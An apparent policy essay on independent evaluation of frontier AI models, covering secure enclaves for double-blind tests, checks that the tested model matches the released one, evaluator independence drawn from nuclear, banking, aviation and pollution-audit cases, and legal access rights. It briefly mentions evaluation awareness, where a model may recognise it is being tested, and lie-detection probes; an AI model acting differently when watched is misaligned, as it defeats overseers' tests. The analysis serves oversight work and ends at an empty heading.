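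Bucknall and colleagues define the problem using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. It is easy to see why an evaluator might need the developer's secrets. The developer has no direct need for the test questions, but it does want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed rules and storing its secrets safely. The easiest way to find out is to watch her work, and then it sees the questions.

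Testers have mostly had to rely on developers' promises. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they keep no record of prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known puzzle test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles rather than risk the fully private one.

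### Four designs

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who can read the questions | Who sees the results | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface: the tester requests activations or fine-tuning | Developer | Both | Both | Tester: the developer keeps no record and runs the right model. Developer: she won't work out its secrets from the results |
| Secure room or company laptop on the developer's premises | Developer | Both, if the developer monitors its machines | Both | Tester: nobody copies her questions. Developer: she won't pass on what she remembers |
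| Remote environment: the tester's code runs beside the model | Developer | Both | Both, after the developer checks them | Tester: the developer won't train on what her code reveals. Developer: its checks will catch secrets in the results |
| Secure enclave: hardware runs a computation that neither side can inspect, and proves what ran | Developer, which sends in an encrypted copy | Tester | Whoever the two sides agree on | Both: the chip maker and the software they approved |

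Through a research interface, a tester might request the activations in one layer while the model reads 500 prompts, or upload examples and query the model after the developer has fine-tuned it on them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as tools for studying large models through such access. The most permissive interface lets a tester run any process on a model without copying it. Even a narrow interface can leak information, though. Bucknall and colleagues note that word probabilities can be enough to work out the width of a model's hidden layers, which a developer may not have disclosed.

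A remote environment lets the tester write whole programs, develop them on a mock model that takes the same kind of input, and then submit them to run on the real one. Bucknall and colleagues discuss one such proposal, which would permit many kinds of audit but require the model's developer to read and approve all the code, so the tester could not keep her methods private.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves, as Tlaie and Farrell recommend. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, or two terabytes, and the developer allows one gigabyte out per day. Stealing the weights would then take about 2,000 days. If one layer produces 10,000 two-byte activations per token, the tester could export that layer's activations for 50,000 tokens a day, enough for 100 transcripts of 500 tokens. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a single layer and 100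 transcripts were enough for a good probe. The limit would make stealing the weights impractical without hindering this kind of test, but it can't protect a secret technique that can be described in a sentence.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing for security, because the weights and data stay under the developer's control. In March 2025 they thought it wasn't yet feasible, because countries might regard foreign inspectors as spies and no international body existed to resolve this. Those objections apply to compulsory inspection across borders, but private evaluators have since worked inside American companies with the companies' consent. On-site testers can also talk to engineers, which none of the remote designs provides for.

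Testers remember what they saw after they leave, so developers rely on contracts to keep it secret. METR keeps secrets in private reports and publishes only what the companies agree to disclose, as it did in its report on four companies. This needs no special hardware, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence it withholds. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality training and clear penalties for leaks, provided that neither weakens whistleblower protections.

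A developer can worry about leaks without suspecting the testers of anything. Tlaie and Farrell rate threats on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on intent to harm. A password-like key posted online by accident ranks lowest on both scales, and espionage by a government ranks highest. Testers' own systems are also a target. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

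### Inside an enclave

An enclave protects data from the owner of the computer it runs on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it does this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that opened up the machine would find only scrambled data.
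3. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the full set of hashes.
4. Each side compares the signed hashes with those of software it trusts. It sends in its own files only if they match.

(Engineers also call the signed record an attestation, but it comes from a chip and says nothing about whether a company's statements are true.)

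These steps protect one customer from a cloud company. In a test, the developer and the tester also need protection from each other, so both must approve every program that will handle their files. But the developer's code for running the model and the tester's code for marking the answers may be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out, so a tester can approve code she can't fully read.

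### A private biology test

Suppose a government institute has 200 unpublished questions about handling dangerous viruses and wants to try them on a developer's unreleased model. The developer rents the enclave, so the developer can switch the machine off but has no other privilege. Both sides check the signed hashes, upload their encrypted files and approve each other's code. Inside the enclave, the model answers the questions and the institute's program marks them. The enclave sends out the results, erases everything and shuts down.

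The institute learns the model's answers and its score, say 150 out of 200, but not the weights. The developer learns that a test took place, how long it ran, and any of the marking code it could read. The cloud company learns who rented the machine and roughly how much data went in and out.

The two sides must agree beforehand on what the developer gets. If it received the answers, it could guess most of the questions, because an answer usually reveals the question. If it received only the 75% score, the institute could reuse the questions on the next model, but the developer's engineers wouldn't know what to fix. A reasonable compromise might be to tell them which topics the model was too helpful about.

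Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't hide them from the model, so an enclave does nothing about evaluation awareness.

### The trials so far

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial much like this example, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The nonprofit OpenMined ran it using PySyft, its software for submitting and approving code. Nothing secret was at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a real developer might want to hide.

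Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The 28 minutes don't appear to include setting up the servers or getting permission to take part.

Both sides had real secrets in the next trial, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own private questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class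 AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and neither tester could see the model's weights.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI took no payment, graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned nothing from the trial about how safe the model is. The trial is still evidence that two organisations will trust this method with real secrets.

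Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues supports a more cautious claim. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's proprietary code or check it against the approved list, because rewriting the code to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what ran.

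Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and part of the checking system, and AVERI had to trust it in places where the full design would have let AVERI check for itself. This was still clearly better than sending the questions through Google's ordinary interface, because the questions were much less likely to end up in training data by accident.

The technical reports on the two trials put an enclave's computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and neither trial measured it. Both reports found that people's time was the bottleneck, and the later one specifically cites legal agreements and code review. Neither gives a total cost. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for OpenMined's work on enclaves for testing leading models. The grant pays for developing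 the tools, so it is a poor guide to the price of one test. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers and the owners of test data.

Tlaie and Farrell said in 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The Gemini trial reduces that doubt for a commercial model small enough to run on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and according to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between those chips could reveal secrets about the model.

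Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them high severity. In one case, the system loaded settings after the software's fingerprint was taken, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that a signed record shows that the intended software ran, but that software may still contain flaws or back doors. Someone competent has to inspect the software, and a small evaluator may need to hire help.

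### Is it the model that customers get?

A developer may be tempted to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, because the version customers like best may not be the one that does best in a safety test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This would be easy to start now, but testers would still have to trust the developer to attach the right identifier to each model.

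Matching hashes would be stronger evidence that the tested model is the one customers use. An enclave could sign a hash of the weights it tested, and the machines that serve customers would have to produce a matching signed hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify that a test ran on the relevant model, and that particular tests ran at regular intervals during training. Neither enclave trial reported checking the model that customers use in this way.

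Even if the weights match, the tested and released products could differ, because filters, hidden instructions and the method of choosing each word also affect what customers see. In addition to checking the hash, a tester could ask the public product some test questions that it doesn't need to keep secret, then compare the answers with those from the test. This would probably catch a crude swap but miss a subtle one.

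### Investigations that change direction

Enclaves are best suited to fixed tests because both sides have to approve each new program, and investigators often decide what to try next after seeing a surprising result. Approval took about 27 minutes in the 2024 trial, so at that pace 40 follow-up experiments would require 18 hours of approvals. Small changes to a program would presumably be approved faster, but the developer could still refuse any of them. An enclave enforces whatever scope the two sides have agreed, even a narrow one.

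Better tools could loosen this limit. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The design would let an auditor record a model's activations and steer its behaviour inside an enclave, with controls on what information leaves. If the developer approved a broad set of these operations once, the auditor could change her experiments without asking again.

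The developer would then know less about what she was doing, which can be a legitimate worry. If it can't read her prompts, it can't tell whether she is asking a helpful-only model for test answers or for a working cyberattack. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A government institute might be able to act as the intermediary for private evaluators.

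Secrecy also limits the help a tester can get from the developer. After an early evaluation by the team that became METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give testers more access and information instead, and that independence may be worth some rediscovery of what the developer already knows. That is persuasive for a test that will be reused on later models, but less so for an investigation like the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, where the researchers needed staff to explain how they had selected the transcripts. A developer could use an enclave for reusable tests and still let investigators into the building.

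## Do overseers who work inside a company, or come from one, stay independent?

An investigator working inside a company can learn things that they couldn't learn through an enclave, such as which engineer to ask about a strange log or which internal test score the staff no longer trust. People keep this knowledge when they change workplaces, so a developer and a tester can share it through secondment, in which an employee is temporarily posted to another organisation and expected to return.

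| Arrangement | Unwritten knowledge that moves | Risk to loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lends staff to a tester | How to get the best out of a model, which training problems keep coming back, what the documents leave out | The person on loan may still draw the developer's salary, own its shares and have a job there to return to |
| A tester lends staff to a developer | How the company really decides things, and which checks people skip | The person on loan depends on her hosts every day and may hope they will hire her |
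| Both sides form a joint team | Each side's methods, for as long as the project lasts | Members share the credit, so the tester ends up judging work she helped to do |

Suppose a developer lends an engineer to a government institute for a year, and she keeps shares worth $500,000. If a harsh report took 2% off the company's value, she would lose $10,000, which might not bother her much. But once she returned to the company a few months later, the managers she had criticised could be deciding her pay. An engineer who had resigned and sold her shares would start with almost as much knowledge and have much less to lose. Her knowledge would slowly go out of date, though, whereas a developer could lend someone new every year. An engineer returning from a loan to UK AISI would also bring back some knowledge of the private tests that the institute tries to hide from developers.

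### Who has moved between developers and testers

Few secondments between AI developers and testers are on public record. The better-documented loans are to UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it isn't clear whether any of those people tested models. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that Faculty placed a member of staff in the department. Faculty is now Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, so it has had people close to both the government and the developer. The department's register of interests mentions another loan, of a research scholar from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit.

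In the United States, a law on staff exchanges lets federal agencies such as CAISI borrow people from universities and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. The METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI may be the closest any tester has come to lending staff to a developer. The two researchers still answered to their own employers, though, so the pilot was more like a long visit than a loan of staff. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards came closer to a joint team.

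Permanent moves are much more common. According to UK AISI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had both worked at OpenAI. Not every senior appointee came from an AI company. UKTN's *AI Security Institute add new executives to top team* (2026) reported Henry de Zoete as UK AISI's new director in August. He had been a government adviser and had founded a consumer start-up.

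The Star reported that UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. People who accept so much less money probably care about the work. But some call it a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to join a developer afterwards has much the same motive to be lenient as one on loan from a developer, even if nobody has promised her anything.

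The British government was strict about the shares held by Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's first chair. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the institute's remit, and in Faculty, which was outside it. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in a fourth company within the remit, Stability AI. The sales used prices from June 2023, when he took the job, so he couldn't profit from any later rise in value. By The Star's figures, Anthropic's value went from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, a factor of 225 before allowing for the new shares that dilute early investors. Few people would have believed a promise to be fair if he had kept his stake.

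Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from (stay out of) purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. Recusal worked badly in a related case in September 2026. Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became UK AISI, joined Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British research funding agency that buys Anthropic's services. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that a government department had reviewed the overlap and agreed safeguards, including recusal. Clifford announced his resignation as chair five days after starting at Anthropic. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. A letter published by the UK Parliament asked the government whether some conflicts are too significant for recusal and require a change of role.

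A purchasing officer with one conflict of interest can sit out one contract. But there are so few leading AI developers that a UK AISI director with a stake in Anthropic would surely have to sit out a large part of the institute's work.

Waiting periods also limit how much testers can use a recruit's expertise. US ethics rules normally bar federal staff from working on matters involving a company that employed them within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. Their knowledge of the company is freshest during that year. CAISI could partly avoid this problem by letting a new recruit explain a developer's systems to the colleagues who will assess them.

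### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants full-time in 1978. Before then, inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO.

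Congress soon worried that inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with a plant's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by limiting the length of postings, tightening its code of conduct, having regional supervisors keep in frequent contact with inspectors, and putting at least two inspectors at every operating site (Travers, 1999, *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy*). It also discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, 2022).

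GAO studied the policy in 1982 and 1983. Its staff interviewed a non-random sample of 21 resident inspectors, along with utilities, campaign groups and foreign regulators. Most of the inspectors said they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly. Some said that after a couple of years, faults that had first seemed isolated began to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems. Forcing inspectors to move every five years would therefore waste a good part of each posting, and it might also lead them to quit. When the NRC reassigned regional inspectors to plants, its annual loss of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%.

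GAO recommended that the NRC encourage inspectors to move but not require it, and use cheaper checks more. Some regional offices gave an inspector a new supervisor every three years, had supervisors visit monthly, or sent inspectors to another plant for about two weeks. One inspector said that seeing other plants helps because judging whether a plant is clean is subjective, and it is easier with other plants to compare.

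The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but GAO noted that the agency's ways of testing for it were limited, and they still look limited. The criteria that GAO reproduced include some sensible warning signs, such as an inspector passing on a plant's information without checking it. But they also favour an inspector who supports management's final decisions and generally agrees with regional managers about how serious an event was. An inspector could therefore score well by being loyal to the NRC, even if both the inspector and the managers were too lenient with the plant. Today's NRC manual defines objectivity as freedom "from both partiality and antagonism", which at least covers bias both for and against a plant.

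The NRC has repeatedly raised the limit on how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. The limit was three years, then five from 1981, and later seven. The commission has since approved ten, citing difficulty in filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, pointed out that inspectors live in the communities around their plants and that the seven-year limit forced them to move. NRC (1997) had already reported four years of rising departures and falling experience among inspectors.

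Before the change, the NRC asked other agencies what they did. NRC's *Benchmarking* found that most set no time limits on postings and that none was concerned about objectivity. At the Department of Energy, most representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The board that oversees defence nuclear sites dropped its limit in 2022 because it decided that keeping posts filled mattered more. But these agencies were reporting on their own staff, and an agency that has grown too close to the people it oversees might not notice.

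The NRC keeps some of the cheaper checks on independence, such as requiring resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site (NRC 2026). A performance measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" received a red rating in 2025, which the NRC blamed on a government shutdown. Its name suggests it tracks whether inspectors visit other plants, but an inspector can do that and still be lenient at his own. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) also lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on postings and objectivity, so the rules evidently still cause confusion.

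A better test would compare what inspectors report late in a posting with what their replacements report soon after arriving. If the replacements kept finding older faults that their predecessors hadn't reported, familiarity would be a likely cause of the omissions. The handover would complicate this comparison, because replacements often overlap with their predecessors for about three months and might learn to overlook the same faults.

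### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors have worried more about examiners getting too close to the banks they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had teams of examiners inside the largest ones. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it invited supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose banks had come through the crisis better, to review its work. They spent just over a week on site, read documents and talked to OCC staff and two banks. Their report, OCC (2013), acknowledges that they couldn't analyse anything in depth.

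The reviewers found that some examiners had worked at the same bank for many years. They warned that such people "may get stale" and become too familiar with its middle managers, which creates at least a perception that the bank has captured them. An examiner who knows only one bank may also assume that its controls are adequate because he has nothing to compare them with. An evaluator embedded at a single AI company could have the same problem. She would see far more than an outsider but still not know whether a monitoring system that misses one incident in ten was unusually bad or the best in the industry.

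The reviewers recommended moving most examiners out of the banks and rotating all of them. The OCC agreed to have fewer examiners on site and to rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks (OCC 2014). Those who stayed in the banks would keep unrestricted, real-time access to the banks' information systems. The OCC also planned to increase the number of specialists who compare banks with one another from 21 to 100. A follow-up review of how well the OCC had carried out the advice (OCC 2016) concluded that supervision was "more effective now than three years ago", as quoted by Mondaq. The OCC had changed many things at once, so rotation may have contributed little to the improvement.

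Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were held back partly by their own managers. In 2009 the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* relied mainly on interviews with staff, who described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of contradicting superiors. One said that regulatory capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job. Interviews after a disaster can't establish how common these problems were, because everyone is looking for an explanation and culture is a convenient one. But the account is plausible, and rotating examiners wouldn't have fixed the problem, because a new examiner still has to get her findings past a cautious boss. Former employees were still complaining five years later,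 according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

Studies of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, give mixed results. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators from their published CVs. More of them moved to banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what you might expect if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. One explanation is that strict, complicated rules make a regulator's expertise more valuable to a bank, which would give ambitious regulators a reason to be tough.

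*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among US patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them and were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for. The difference may be that patent examiners can do firms valuable favours, and few people check their individual decisions. AI testers resemble both groups. Developers value skill at breaking safeguards, so testers gain from finding faults and being known for it. But they make many small decisions about wording and emphasis that readers never see.

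The institution a tester works for can affect their judgment even if they aren't looking for a job in the industry. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state bank supervisors, using a rule that makes them take turns examining the same bank. The federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings nearly twice as often. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained this, and thought state supervisors probably gave more weight to the local economy. Alternating two AI testers with different sponsors could reveal similar differences that neither tester was aware of.

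### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers such as Boeing use their own employees to do much of its certification work, which goes further than stationing inspectors in a company. These employees represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. They know the aircraft as well as anyone does, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them.

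Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee spent about 18 months reviewing documents and conducting interviews for its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the slow response, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting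 it.

A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020. It found the delegation system effective and recommended that the FAA keep it. Both conclusions could be right, since a system may work for hundreds of routine decisions and fail on the one that could delay a launch. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own experts, so the crashes might not have been prevented even if the FAA had employed every inspector directly.

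Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law protects those employees' right to talk to the agency directly. AI developers could give their staff the same right to talk to outside evaluators, which might ease the fears that OpenAI's dismissals raised.

### When the company no longer pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to measuring q from the earlier worked example, the chance that a tester reports a known fault in full. Factories there had to have their pollution audited by private firms, which they chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned 473 plants to either this system or a new one.

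At plants under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was genuine, q was only about 0.12 (7 / 59). Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they became more honest only where the new rules applied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

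This is stronger evidence than anything from the nuclear or banking cases because, apart from the new system, the two groups of plants differed only by chance. It doesn't show which of the changes had an effect, since every plant under the new system got all of them. The old system was also very bad, so the same reforms will help much less if AI evaluators already report most of what they find.

The nuclear industry has long had a version of central payment. In 1999, according to Travers, the NRC billed reactor owners for nearly all of their resident inspectors' time. The owners couldn't choose their inspectors or negotiate the fee.

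### NASA's software checkers and the research centres

NASA tries to combine access and independence by dividing up control. A separate programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, checks the software for NASA's most important missions. It receives a mission's requirements, designs, code and test results, and has three kinds of independence taken from an engineering standard for checking software.

Technical independence means the checkers didn't help develop the software, so they are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. Managerial independence means they choose which parts to examine and how, and can report problems upwards without the developers' permission. Financial independence means the mission doesn't control their budget, so it can't cut their funding after an awkward finding. A team that lacks one of these can lose much of the benefit of the others. For example, freedom to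 choose what to examine helps little if the client can stop paying for the work.

Measured this way, METR's November agreement with OpenAI gives METR technical independence but only part of the other two kinds, because OpenAI chose the training run and could withdraw the free computing it gave METR. NASA's checkers are also less independent than they look, because they and the missions ultimately answer to the same administrator. If the whole agency were in a hurry to launch, the mission's managers couldn't interfere with the checkers' budget or choice of tests, but the administrator could.

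The US government also uses federally funded research and development centres, which nonprofits, universities or companies run for a sponsoring agency. The agreements usually last up to five years, and the agency can renew them after a review. Federal purchasing rules give the centres more access to government and supplier data than a normal contractor gets, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, a centre must be free from organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and not use its privileged information to compete with private companies.

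NIST, which houses CAISI, already sponsors one such centre for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE. A centre for AI evaluation could credibly address developers' fear of leaks, because it would have no commercial products to improve with what it learned. Accenture would probably have to stop promoting Anthropic's tools before it could run one. The centre would still depend on its sponsor for money, so it might be more willing to criticise developers than to criticise the government. Suppliers often share data with these centres because they want government contracts, but that motive is weaker for a company whose customers are mostly private.

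### How much of this applies to AI

Paying evaluators from a central pool would work as well in AI as in Gujarat, though the pool would have to cover computing as well as fees. Random assignment would be harder because evaluators' skills differ. Any competent engineer could measure the smoke from any of 473 plants, but Apollo Research and Goodfire have different skills, and the wrong one might be picked in a lottery. It would be easier to use a lottery to choose which weeks of logs a team examines, or which other team checks its work.

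Repeat checks don't have to take much work. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,200 transcripts and leaves ten serious incidents out of its report, through carelessness or to go easy on the developer. A second team that rereads a random 120 has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. An evaluator who knew this would have good reason to leave nothing out. However, the developer would have to give the second team access, and the two teams might honestly disagree about what counts as serious. It is also harder to repeat a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users than a pollution reading.

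How often to rotate overseers is harder to decide. A nuclear inspector who needs 18 months to learn a plant spends 30% of a five-year posting doing so, but only 15% of a ten-year one. If an AI evaluator needed two months to learn a developer's systems, that would take up half of a four-month assignment like Apollo's and about 8% of a two-year one. This favors longer postings, but only up to a point, because a reactor stays much the same for decades, whereas much of what an evaluator knows about a particular model may be useless after a year. Her friendships with the staff will last longer than that, and they could make her less independent. A posting of a year or two therefore seems a more reasonable starting point for AI than the NRC's ten, though nobody has tried enough postings of that length to know.

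Some of the simpler checks that GAO described would preserve all of an evaluator's knowledge. Her employer could leave her in place and change the person who supervises her and edits her reports. It could also send two people instead of one. Short visits to other companies would give her the comparisons that single-bank examiners lacked, but developers have discussed barring evaluators from working with two developers at once. A senior colleague who reads the reports from every company might provide much of the same benefit with less risk of a leak.

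AI evaluators also have very few potential clients. Auditors in Gujarat who annoyed one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, and they were still not fully truthful in their reports. An AI evaluator who loses one leading developer as a client may lose a quarter of the models worth testing. Nuclear inspectors don't have this worry, because a utility can't remove an inspector it dislikes.

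## Can law give testers access without the developer's goodwill?

Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant, so they don't need the operator to invite them back. Most AI testers have no such right, and they can lose future contracts if they publish a harsh report. Suppose an evaluator hopes for four more $500,000 contracts with a developer, and a critical report would cut its chance of getting each one from 90% to 50%. Publishing the report would reduce the evaluator's expected revenue by $800,000 (4 × 0.4 × $500,000).

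A legal right of access could remove a tester's risk of losing access over harsh findings, but only if the right belongs to that particular tester. If a law only requires developers to admit some tester, a developer can still rehire lenient testers and drop harsh ones. The law therefore has to address who chooses the tester, as well as what the tester may see.

### Europe's power to open a model

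The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the nuclear arrangement. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or when the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk to the Union as a whole. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

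If the Commission appointed a private evaluator as its expert, the evaluator could test a model without the developer's invitation. But Article 92 lets the Commission investigate models; it doesn't require developers to submit every model for testing before release. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. OpenAI said it never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 92 to examine that model.

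The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act, deals with private evaluators more directly. Signatories promise them "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. One of the three standards it allows, "best practice", is partly circular, because current practice depends on what developers already choose to give. If they all offered a week of black-box queries, that could pass as best practice.

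### Audits in American law

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. Two California bills took other approaches in their 2025 versions. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits, but a developer that cared more about its secrets than that protection could have declined. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have given auditors a right of access.

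The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, goes much further. It would require two kinds of audit, though the developer would choose the auditor for both.

The milder kind would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. Each would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company was following its own published safety framework. The auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. It isn't clear whether a deal like Accenture's, to promote Anthropic's tools, would count as a financial interest. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

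Companies that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models that only their staff use. The verifier could ask for unredacted records and access to any staff or systems, as reasonably necessary for its work. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the government's copy. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model.

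The bill would also discourage verifiers from being lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. However, the bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether they do, and a developer could hire the most lenient one. The bill has no rule on when a developer may replace its verifier, though the Commerce Department could add one when it writes the licensing regulations.

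The developer would publish the verifier's report, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and security. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction went too far, they could have the Commerce Department review it, reading the full report in private if necessary. This review would be close to the outside arbiter that OpenAI's agreements with its assessors lack. But the verifier couldn't ask for a review, and the bill gives it no right to publish anything on its own.

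### The Hugging Face attack under the bill

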